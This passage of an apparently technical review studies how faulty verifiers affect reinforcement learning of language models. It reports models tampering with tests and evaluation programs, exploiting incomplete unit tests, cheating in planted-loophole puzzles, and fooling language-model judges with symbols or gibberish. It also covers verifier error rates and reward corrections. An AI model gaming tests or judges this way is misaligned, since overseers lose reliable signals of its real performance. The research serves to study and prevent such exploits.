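After fine-tuning on this data, models that had resisted exploiting the test began reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, began to exploit it within 100 steps and reached rates of 80 to 90 percent. Other models exploited it much less, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all, so exposure to the shortcut was not enough by itself to make a model rely on it.

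A measured shortcut rate near zero is a poor predictor of how soon the agent will start using the shortcut. A shortcut that appears in 1 in 1,000 answers has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, yet training with 512 rollouts per step would typically produce it within the first few steps.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of tampering examples in a fixed set of 2,000, using 5, 10 or 20 percent. In all three small models they tested, the exploit rose latest with the 5 percent share. In Llama-3.2-3B, all the shares eventually led to an exploit rate of about 80 percent, as expected under replicator growth if the shares changed only the shortcut's starting frequency. In the two Qwen models, however, exploit rates levelled off at about 19 and 40 percent with the 5 percent share, while the larger shares led to rates between 45 and 52 percent. The examples must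 therefore have changed something besides the starting frequency.

They also affected which exploit the model used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B tampered almost exclusively with the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which found a shortcut through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle instead.

### When honest reward is scarce

Several studies suggest that a shortcut takes over more easily when the model seldom succeeds at the intended task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied models that could modify the program that evaluates them. The models first tried to tamper with the program and failed, then retreated from tampering, and later returned to it and succeeded. This return depended strongly on how little reward the models could earn from the intended task during the retreat.

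One possible reason is how GRPO computes advantages. A tampering rollout has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only success in a group of 16, but only 0.9 if eight honest rollouts also succeed. The update then reinforces each of those eight as strongly as the tampering rollout.

Wu and Tang extract a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts, score each rollout by how strongly it follows that direction, and reduce the advantage of high-scoring rollouts during training. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered the exploit rate of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, from 99.9 to 24.9 percent and raised the share of LeetCode problems it solved from 1.2 to 12.0 percent. Suppressing the same direction while the model generated its answers was less effective, leaving the exploit rate at 72.3 percent. The 12 percent accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what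 training on a sound evaluator would have achieved.

Difficulty also matters for models that aren't being trained. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five already trained models on puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with a planted way to cheat. Most models cheated more often as the puzzles got harder. In another test, three models played ten games in a row with a memory of the earlier ones. They often took several games to find the cheat, but once they had used it, they nearly always used it again. A model can therefore discover a cheat and quickly start repeating it within a single conversation, without any change to its parameters.

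### Signs before onset

Developers might get a warning if a model understands a loophole before it exploits it often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs of this early understanding. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and reserved a complete set to measure the true reward.

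At intervals during training, the model answered three kinds of question about fixed candidate programs: whether the program solves the task, whether it would pass the tests, and what weakness in the tests it might exploit. Two other language models graded the answers. The model's scores passed the same threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting test results and step 103 for identifying weaknesses.

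This study counts a program as an exploit if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Sustained exploitation, defined as an exploit rate of at least 25 percent in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The true score had peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12, while the observed score rose to 0.86.

A combined measure of the three abilities predicted later exploitation better than the current exploit rate alone. Among saved versions of the model that exploited the tests less than 5 percent of the time, the average exploit rate 20 steps later was 5 percent for those with a low combined score and 37 percent for those with a high score.

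The first two signs may not be specific to shortcuts. A model that gets better at programming without learning a shortcut should also get better at recognizing correct programs and predicting test results. Beigi and colleagues would need to train a model on the true reward from the first step to show how early these abilities appear without a loophole.

One experiment changed the reward during training. It switched to the complete tests at about step 180, when the exploit rate was 40 percent. The exploit rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the combined score hardly changed. After 80 steps, the experiment restored the original reward, and the exploit rate reached 25 percent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

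Starting at 3 percent instead of a much lower frequency explains part of that speed, but a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. In the original run, the rate rose from 25 percent at step 164 to 40 percent at step 180. Under replicator growth at that pace, going from 3 to 25 percent would take about 55 steps, or a little over 40 if the rate is capped at the 65 percent where it levelled off. The model took only 22 steps, so it seems to have kept some tendency to exploit the tests that didn't show in its behaviour under the true reward.

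This also makes the combined score less useful as a warning. It stayed high under the true reward, when the model had almost stopped exploiting loopholes. A high score indicates that the model can find and use a loophole, but developers still have to check whether one exists.

### The missing comparison

To settle which comes first, researchers need the ratio

(time until the shortcut passes a threshold, training on the observed reward) ÷ (time until accuracy reaches a target, training on the true reward)

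A ratio above 1 means that developers could reach the target and stop before the shortcut takes over. The second run has to use the true reward because a spreading shortcut can interrupt learning of the intended task. In Beigi and colleagues' original run, the true score peaked at 0.49 about 60 steps before sustained exploitation, so the model learned part of the task first. But that run doesn't show whether 0.49 was the model's limit or whether early exploits were already displacing programs that attempted the intended task.

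None of the onset studies in this section measured the ratio, although most include a run that partly resembles the one they would need. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026) has perhaps the closest design. Helff and colleagues trained models to find a general rule that sorts examples into groups. A weak verifier checked only whether the output sorted the given examples correctly, so a model could pass by listing the answers one by one instead of finding the rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, the observed and true rewards diverged from about step 250, with a gap of 3.5 points out of 10 at step 500. A stricter verifier, which also checked the output on a version of the problem with the same structure, kept the gap near zero. A small gap shows that the model took no shortcut, but it doesn't show how quickly the model learned to find rules.

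| Study | Closest run to one on the true reward | Result of that run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Same training without the bonus | Final scores of 47.4 and 33.3 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Same training after removing the tampering examples | True reward of about 0.78, almost no exploits |
| Wu and Tang | Same loophole with reduced advantages | Accuracy of 12.0%, exploit rate of 24.9% |
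| Helff and colleagues | Same task with the stricter verifier | Gap between rewards near zero |
| Beigi and colleagues | Switch to the complete tests at step 180 | Exploit rate down from 40% to 6% in 20 steps |

Khalifa and colleagues' run from uncontaminated data can stand in for training on the true reward. In their puzzle, the observed and true rewards differ only when the model tampers, so a model that almost never tampers receives nearly the true reward throughout. Starting from the uncontaminated data, Qwen2.5-7B learned the puzzle, and its true reward settled at about 0.78. Starting from the contaminated data, it turned to tampering within 100 steps, and its true reward fell. The shortcut therefore overtook honest learning in this case. The ratio of the two learning times can't be calculated, because Khalifa and colleagues didn't report how many steps the honest run needed to reach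 a given accuracy, and the two runs began from slightly different models.

Egashira and colleagues trained the same models with both faulty and correct checkers. But their triggers were mostly words and phrases the models already used, so those runs provide little evidence about shortcuts that take time to discover.

The missing experiment would compare runs trained on the faulty reward with runs trained on the true one, keeping the starting model, the sequence of problems and all other settings the same. In both sets of runs, researchers would track accuracy on new problems and how often the agent used the shortcut, and they would count rollouts as well as steps.

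Each set needs many runs because onset varied so much between Deng and colleagues' repeated runs that a ratio from one pair could be badly wrong. If a run never reaches onset, recording its final step as the onset makes onset look too early. Standard methods for incomplete waiting times avoid this error.

To separate discovery from amplification, the researchers could also vary how often the model uses the shortcut at the start, by fine-tuning it on different shares of shortcut examples as Khalifa and colleagues did, and repeat the comparison on easy and hard problems. If the model learns the shortcut sooner because it rarely earns reward by solving problems as intended, the ratio should be lowest on the hard problems.

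Deng and colleagues' set-up could supply most of this with little compute. Their verifier already runs the full tests on every program and accepts any program that passes either those tests or the loophole check, so training on the true reward only requires removing the loophole check. They report that ten runs of the smaller model took about 133 GPU-hours.

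## Whether real reward errors behave like random noise

Most evidence that models tolerate faulty rewards comes from experiments with random errors. Lv et al. and Plesner et al., for example, randomly flipped some of a correct verifier's verdicts. A real verifier's errors have causes, such as an unusual way of writing an answer or a case that nobody tested. Tolerance of random flips is useful only if real errors affect training in a similar way.

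### How often verifiers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from four maths datasets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct after confirming on 1,000 examples that it nearly always agreed with human annotators. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99 percent of the time. But the checkers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and 22 percent on a harder dataset. One checker rejected over half of the correct answers to general science questions.

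Gupta and Joshi collect similar measurements for other verifiers. The last column below gives J, computed by treating their percentages as false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Verifier | Test material | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Maths with artificially altered answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
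| Weak judge with a rubric | Medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

J is well above zero in every row. If these errors were random, all five verifiers would slow learning without stopping it.

Unit tests err mostly by accepting incorrect code. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests in HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 80-fold lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9 percent. In SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks, though this doesn't show how often a model in training would find such a loophole.

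### Why some verifiers reject and others accept

A rule-based checker accepts an answer only if its rules show that the answer equals the key. Wrong answers almost never pass by accident, but the checker can reject a correct answer written in a form its programmer didn't foresee. Huang and colleagues give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Unit tests can make the opposite error and accept an incorrect program, because they accept any program that passes every test, and a few tests cover only a few inputs.

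A language-model judge has no fixed criteria for accepting an answer, and text in the answer can influence its verdict. Huang and colleagues suggest that judges that write out their reasoning are especially vulnerable, because the answer can steer that reasoning before the verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the "answer" was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1.

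There are exceptions in both directions. AceMath-7B-RM is a language model, but it errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. When language models wrote extra tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9 percent of them were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi therefore conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on its type.

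### Errors that fall on the same problems

Real reward errors are also concentrated on particular problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

The effect of these errors on learning depends on how they are distributed across problems. Suppose a model solves each hard problem in one attempt out of eight. With a perfect verifier, 66 percent of its groups of eight rollouts contain a rewarded answer. If the verifier rejects 49 percent of correct answers independently, the share falls to 41 percent, and the model learns more slowly. If the verifier instead rejects every correct answer to 49 percent of the problems, perhaps because their answer keys have an awkward form, the model never receives a reward on those problems, however long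 it trains. It can improve on them only by applying what it learns from other problems.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tried to measure this clustering. The study sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and estimated how strongly errors within a group go together. The correlation was 0.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.56. By a standard formula from survey research, eight answers then carry as much information about verifier error as

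8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent answers

The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs, about 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

Xin acknowledges that part of this correlation may come from differences in problem difficulty. If a verifier errs 5 percent of the time on half the problems and 75 percent of the time on the other half, the correlation across all groups is 0.51, even though the errors on any one problem are independent. Most of the answers had no human label, and Xin doesn't explain how verifier errors were identified without one. If some ordinary wrong answers were counted as verifier errors, difficulty would account for even more of the correlation.

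Correlated errors within a group aren't necessarily harmful. If a checker rejects all eight answers in a group, the group has no effect on training. Plesner and colleagues found that inverting the rewards for whole groups harmed models less than inverting them for single rollouts. But they redrew the errors each time a problem came up, whereas a rule-based checker makes the same mistake about the same answer every time.

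### Wrong answer keys and leaky tests

Two studies from 2026 trained models on persistent errors and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. They started from a published set of these answers, but 8 of the 20 they sampled were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because a checker had rejected an equivalent form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 models and manual inspection, they removed 16.4 percent of the set, leaving 12,769 problems.

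After three passes through this data, the same model was 9.0 points less accurate on MATH-500 when trained with every key wrong than when trained on correct keys. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10 percent of keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring reward errors. MBPP, the collection of Python exercises that Plesner and colleagues also used, has about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 exercises for 400 steps, with five runs rewarded by the original tests and five by the extra tests. Zhang set the main question and the criterion for success before training began.

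| | Zhu and Kang | Zhang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Keys replaced by the model's own mistakes | Too few tests to catch some wrong programs |
| Reward for correct answers on affected problems | None | Full |
| Extent | 10 to 100% of problems | About 15% of rewarded programs |
| Training reward, compared with clean training | 149% higher with all keys wrong | 8.37 points higher |
| Held-out accuracy, compared with clean training | 1.5 to 9.8 points lower | 0.20 points lower |

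Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the 95 percent upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points. The model's ability therefore hardly declined, although the training reward was a misleading measure of progress.

The two results are closer than they look, because the leaky tests were quite accurate overall. About half of all rollouts passed both sets of tests, and about 15 percent of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so the original tests accepted about 18 percent of failing programs. Zhang then audited every wrongly rewarded program and found that only 48 percent (interval 36 to 61 percent) were really wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests. That puts the false-positive rate closer to 9 percent and J at about 0.9. Random errors at that rate would also have done little harm, and Zhu and Kang's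 loss was small with 10 percent of the keys wrong.

Harm would also have been hard to detect in Zhang's experiment, because training improved held-out accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a second set of exercises. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain.

It matters more whether correct answers still earn a reward. With a leaky test suite, correct and wrong programs can both pass, and training reinforces them equally. The share of wrong programs among those rewarded stayed roughly constant, as expected from the replicator calculation for two behaviours with the same reward. With a wrong answer key, a correct answer earns nothing and one particular wrong answer earns the full reward. The false-negative rate for that problem is 1, so J cannot be above zero.

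It also matters whether a wrong answer to one problem helps with another. On the exercise where wrong programs earned the most reward, all 55 verified wrong programs were different, and Zhang found no trick that worked across exercises. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. By contrast, a planted trigger such as "python" lets a model earn reward on every problem with one habit.

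Zhang repeated the experiment with small DeepSeek and Llama models and again found no increase in the share of wrong programs. In runs of 800 steps, the evidence was strong for the DeepSeek model, but for the Llama model a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

Zhu and Kang also studied natural errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They found errors in 372 of the 600 examples they checked (62 percent). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on corrected ones. The errors were ordinary human mistakes and the models included GPT-OSS-120B, so the harm isn't specific to artificial labels or to Qwen.

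### Rule-based checkers against judges

A language model judge could accept correct answers that rule-based checkers wrongly reject. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with a combined verifier, in which a small language model rechecked every answer that the rules had rejected. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0 percent before training to 55.0 percent with the rules alone and 57.3 percent with the combined verifier. The gap didn't close with further training, which suggests that the false negatives had reduced final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

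They then fine-tuned the small judge on labelled verdicts, which made it more accurate. It now accepted 62 percent of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49 percent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it did worse as a reward. Around step 450, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The best version saved during training scored 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone.

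A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of its value in training. The original judge also had weaknesses, and accepted meaningless symbols in 23.6 percent of tests. The policy never exploited these weaknesses, and Huang and colleagues suspect it was too weak to do so. A judge that gives a verdict without first writing any reasoning almost never accepted the attacks, and its reward in training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

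Chance also affects whether training collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs with the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so the judge's error rate alone could not have predicted whether a given run would collapse.

### What pretraining contributes

A model may also appear to tolerate a bad reward because its improvement depends little on what is rewarded. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same unrelated rewards. Most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

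Random rewards have a J of zero, so on average they should not push the model in any direction. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gain.

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. With a limit of 20 percent, training stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a fifth, and stops discouraging it once its probability has fallen by a fifth. Random rewards reinforce and discourage a token equally often until it reaches one of these limits, after which only the push back towards its old probability remains. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach only the lower limit, because a rise of a fifth would take its probability to 1.08. Clipping can therefore limit how far likely tokens fall without limiting how far they rise, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.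 Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which may help it with maths.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains from incorrect rewards to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards led to stable gains.

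Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, argue that clipping has too little effect to explain the gain, which they attribute instead to the strength of the model. They report that some models outside the Qwen family also improve with random rewards.

The clipping and contamination explanations are compatible. The model could have memorized correct answers from contaminated training data, and clipping could then have made it produce them more often, even with a random reward. Chen and colleagues' evidence is harder to reconcile with either explanation. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

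Whichever explanation is right, the result changes how to interpret other experiments on this model, because only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on the rewards being correct. If a noisy verifier led to a gain of 25 points, it would seem to have preserved 86 percent of the benefit, but it would have preserved less than half of those 7.7 points. Zhu and Kang's loss of 9 points with entirely wrong keys is about as large as the full 7.7. Their model also did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

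Shao and colleagues had found that training on a set of supposedly wrong answer keys lowered the MATH-500 score by less than 5 points. Zhu and Kang's correction of those keys undermines that finding but doesn't affect the result with random rewards. Zhu and Kang also tested random keys, such as an arbitrary whole number, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Unlike a random reward, a random key gives correct answers nothing and rewards only a guess that happens to match, so it may teach the model to guess.

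Pretraining cannot explain all the tolerance in the earlier experiments. When J was zero, Rad and colleagues' model barely improved and Lv and colleagues' model didn't learn at all, so the improvement at higher values of J must have come mostly from the information in the reward.

### Whether structure matters more than rate

In an October 2026 preprint, independent researchers Gupta and Joshi offer a way to reconcile these findings. They argue that the structure of the errors determines the kind of outcome, and their rate determines how severe it is. Random errors mostly cause delay, while false positives that the policy can trigger cause a plateau or a collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger cause a gradual or limited loss.

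Much of the evidence suggests that a verifier's error rate alone does not predict how well it will work as a reward. In two comparisons, ranking verifiers by error rate would have given the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues' models tolerated frequent random false positives but collapsed under the "python" fault, and Huang and colleagues' more accurate judge worked less well as a reward.

Gupta and Joshi's classification is less convincing for Zhu and Kang's experiment. It counts wrong answer keys among the errors that a policy cannot exploit, but the model earned a 149 percent higher reward on those keys than on correct ones, which Zhu and Kang describe as exploitation. The wrong keys were mistakes that the model already tended to make, so it could trigger the false positives often. Such errors seem exploitable by Gupta and Joshi's own definition, yet accuracy fell steadily as the share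 of wrong keys grew, with no sudden collapse. It may be better to classify errors by whether one behaviour earns undeserved rewards on many problems.

The classification also risks being circular. If researchers call an error exploitable only after seeing a model exploit it, the claim that exploitable errors do more harm is nearly true by definition. To be useful, the classification has to predict the outcome before training. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage is meant to do this, but so far they have tested it only on planted phrases. Zhang's audit, which sampled only 16 programs per exercise before training, predicted which exercises would leak reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but did not predict harm.

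The disagreement over noise rates is also partly about how researchers describe similar losses. Lv and colleagues presented their results as robustness when their model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with rewards inverted for 40 percent of questions. Zhu and Kang called the noise destructive, though their model lost just over 3 points with half the answer keys wrong.

The evidence behind the synthesis is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and several important results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects, not their size, because the models and training budgets differ too much between studies. Results from other model families are mixed. Zhang's findings on leaked reward also held for DeepSeek and Llama, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated.

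### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies compared a real verifier with random errors at the same rate. To do so, researchers would need a task with both a fallible verifier and a reliable one, and would train copies of the same model with five rewards:

1. the reliable verifier's verdicts;
2. the fallible verifier's verdicts;
3. the reliable verdicts, flipped at random for each rollout at the fallible verifier's error rates;
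4. the reliable verdicts, flipped at the same rates for each problem, but so that the same answer to the same problem always receives the same verdict;
5. a coin toss.

If the fallible verifier and the random flips led to the same learning curve, real errors would behave like random noise in that task. If the persistent flips did as much harm as the fallible verifier and the random flips did less, the extra harm would come from persistence. If the fallible verifier did more harm than the persistent flips, the difference would probably come from a pattern in its errors that the model can carry from one problem to the next. Training with rewards assigned by coin toss would show how much of the improvement occurs even when the reward carries no information.

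The error rates would have to keep matching the fallible verifier's as the policy changes, since a rate measured before training can soon be out of date. The models should come from several families, and the final test should be newer than all of them. Each run should continue until accuracy levels off, to distinguish slower learning from a permanent loss of accuracy.

Zhang's set-up already includes the first two rewards, so the other three would be a modest addition. But with five runs per reward, the results were uncertain by 0.6 to 0.8 points either way, and training gained only about two points on that task. Differences between the rewards would be easier to see on a task with more room for improvement.

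## Whether correcting the errors recovers the lost samples

A designer who knows how often a verifier errs can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. This may not make learning as fast as it would be with a clean reward, because an adjustment can remove bias without adding information about which outputs were right.

### Undoing known errors

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose average equals the true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Let a be the surrogate for an output that the verifier accepts and b the surrogate for one that it rejects. The averages come out right if

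(1 − FNR) × a + FNR × b = 1 for correct outputs

FPR × a + (1 − FPR) × b = 0 for wrong outputs

The solution is a = (1 − FPR) ÷ J and b = −FPR ÷ J. One formula covers both cases, with r as the observed reward:

surrogate = (r − FPR) ÷ J

With 20 percent false positives and 10 percent false negatives, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. An accepted output gets a corrected reward of 0.8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ −0.29. The corrected reward then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1 for correct outputs and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0 for wrong ones.

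The correction adds variance. A clean verifier gives every correct output the same reward, while the surrogate reward has a variance of 0.09 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.18 for a correct output and 0.16 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.33 for a wrong one. Dividing by J enlarges every error, so the variance grows quickly as J shrinks. The table assumes equal false-positive and false-negative rates.

| J | Accepted output gets | Rejected output gets | Variance | 1/J² |
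| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | −0.21 | 0.26 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.8 | 100 |

The last column comes from a theorem about Q-learning. Wang and colleagues assume known error rates and a simulator that can sample any action in any state. With S states, A actions and T rounds of updates, an agent trained on surrogate rewards comes within ε of the best policy's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples of at most the order of

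S × A × T × log(S × A × T ÷ δ) ÷ [ε² × (1 − γ)² × J²]

This bound is 1/J² times the corresponding bound for clean rewards. With more than two reward levels, a confusion matrix lists how often each true level turns into each observed one, and its determinant takes the place of J.

### When the correction matters

In the earlier problem of finding the better of two actions, the number of trials needed without a correction also grew as 1/J² for small J. Using the surrogate does not change the number of trials for that comparison, because it multiplies both the gap between the two averages and the noise by 1/J.

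A noisy verdict also carries less information than a clean one. If half the outputs are correct, a clean verdict carries one bit about whether an output is correct. With the error rates in the worked example, a noisy verdict carries about 0.4 bits, and no formula applied to the verdict can increase that.

The correction can still let an agent learn a task it would otherwise never learn. Suppose one action has a true reward of 2, but noise turns it into a 0 in 60 percent of cases, while another action always gives 1. The better action's observed reward averages 0.8, so an uncorrected agent prefers the worse action however long it trains. The surrogate replaces each observed 2 with a 5, which restores the average to 2.

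Adding a constant to every reward can also do harm when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 for every step until the pole falls. If noise turns 70 percent of these rewards into −1, each step averages −0.4, and the agent does best by dropping the pole at once. At a noise setting of 0.7, a standard deep Q-learning agent scored 17.2 out of 200 when trained on the noisy rewards and 185.8 when trained on surrogate rewards calculated from the known error rates.

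Wang and colleagues also estimate the error rates during training. They collect repeated rewards for the same action in the same state, treat the most common value as the true one, and count how often the others occur. This requires the true reward to stay the same while the noise varies. In five Atari games at a noise setting of 0.3, correcting rewards with the estimated rates raised the total score by 80.8 percent over uncorrected training. About 70 percent of that gain came from Carnival, and the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

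Voting of this kind doesn't suit most verifiers for language models, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice, and a rule-based checker repeats its mistakes when it scores the same answer again.

### Borrowing evidence from similar states

An agent can recover more information if it can assume that similar situations have similar rewards. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, train an extra network that relies on this assumption. The network divides the range of rewards into intervals and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall into each one, given the state, action and next state. The agent then moves the observed reward into the most likely interval.

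For example, suppose the intervals have width 1 and noise has changed a true reward of 7.3 to 2.3. If the network has learned that rewards in this situation usually fall between 7 and 8, it adds 5 and restores 7.3. The method assumes that the noise depends only on the true reward and that the true interval remains the most common one. With ten intervals, the true one can remain the most common even if noise moves 70 percent of the rewards, as long as the moved rewards are spread evenly over the other nine.

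The basic version must be given the number of intervals and the range, but a general version estimates both. It trains several networks with different numbers of intervals and looks for the point where adding more intervals stops making the rewards harder to predict. That point should match the number of intervals in the noise.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated robots under 12 noise settings each. Each version had the best return, or came within 5 percent of it, in 44 of the 48 cases. The best existing method did so in 11 or 12. Surrogate rewards did worse than uncorrected training on two of the robots, even though they used the true confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the surrogate depends only on the observed reward, not on the situation in which it occurred.

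Averaged over all noise settings, the basic version earned 81 percent of the return of ordinary training on clean rewards for the robot HalfCheetah, 93 percent for Walker2d, and more than 100 percent for Hopper. These figures measure returns, so they don't show how many samples the agent saved. If the fault is permanent, such as a verifier that always accepts "Certainly", the most common observed reward is false, and the network would learn the fault.

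*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) deals with permanent faults, using the setting Everitt and colleagues introduced. Its method works if corrupt states stand out from their surroundings. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of any two states must differ by no more than that distance. In the observed rewards, corrupt states must violate this limit more severely than any sound state does.

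The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they conflict with the others. It marks the worst as corrupt, then the next, until no conflicts remain. It then gives each corrupt state the lowest reward consistent with its uncorrupted neighbours. In one test, a corner of a grid shows a reward of 11 but is worth 6. The tile next to it is worth 7, which limits the corner's reward to between 6 and 8. The agent uses 6, so it has no reason to go there.

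Mancuso and colleagues measured sample complexity directly, as the number of episodes until the agent's average observed return reached its best value.

| Grid and reward | Method | Episodes | Ratio to clean | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt corners | None | 5,421 | 0.17 | 48 |
| Corrupt corners | Detection | 57,000 | 1.81 | 64 |
| Corners, clean reward | None | 31,410 | 1.00 | 64 |
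| Corrupt tiles on the way | None | 4,194 | 0.09 | 48 |
| Corrupt tiles on the way | Detection | 94,380 | 2.08 | 64 |
| On the way, clean reward | None | 45,310 | 1.00 | 64 |

Detection recovered all of the true reward but needed about twice as many episodes as clean training. When Mancuso and colleagues ran it on clean rewards, it needed only 3 and 14 percent more episodes than the ordinary agent. They attribute most of the extra episodes under corruption to the smaller differences in reward between good and bad policies, but warn that the measurements are noisy.

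Without detection, the agent learned the shortcut in 9 to 17 percent of the time it needed to learn the intended task from the true reward, a ratio that the studies of onset lacked. But the shortcut was to walk in a straight line, which is easier to find than most exploits of a verifier.

The smoothness assumption suits physical positions better than written answers. Changing one digit can turn a correct solution into a wrong one, so two almost identical answers may have opposite true rewards. The method would also miss a fault that covers a whole region, because the corrupt states would have similar rewards to their neighbours.

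### The same correction inside GRPO

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the surrogate reward to language models under the name backward correction. Using it directly in GRPO has no effect. In a group of eight outputs with three accepted, the surrogate rewards of 1.14 and −0.29 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.69, so the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, the same as with the uncorrected rewards.

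Cai and colleagues avoid this by dividing by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. The correction still has only a modest effect. Subtracting an average removes the constant, so the correction only multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/J, and they train with AdamW, an optimizer that largely cancels constant factors in the update.

Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It skips the usual advantage and multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by

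FNR for an accepted output

FNR − 1 for a rejected output

With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct output gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. The update lowers the probability of wrong outputs, and the probability of correct ones rises because the probabilities must add up to 1. On average, the update has the same direction as the clean update and J times its size.

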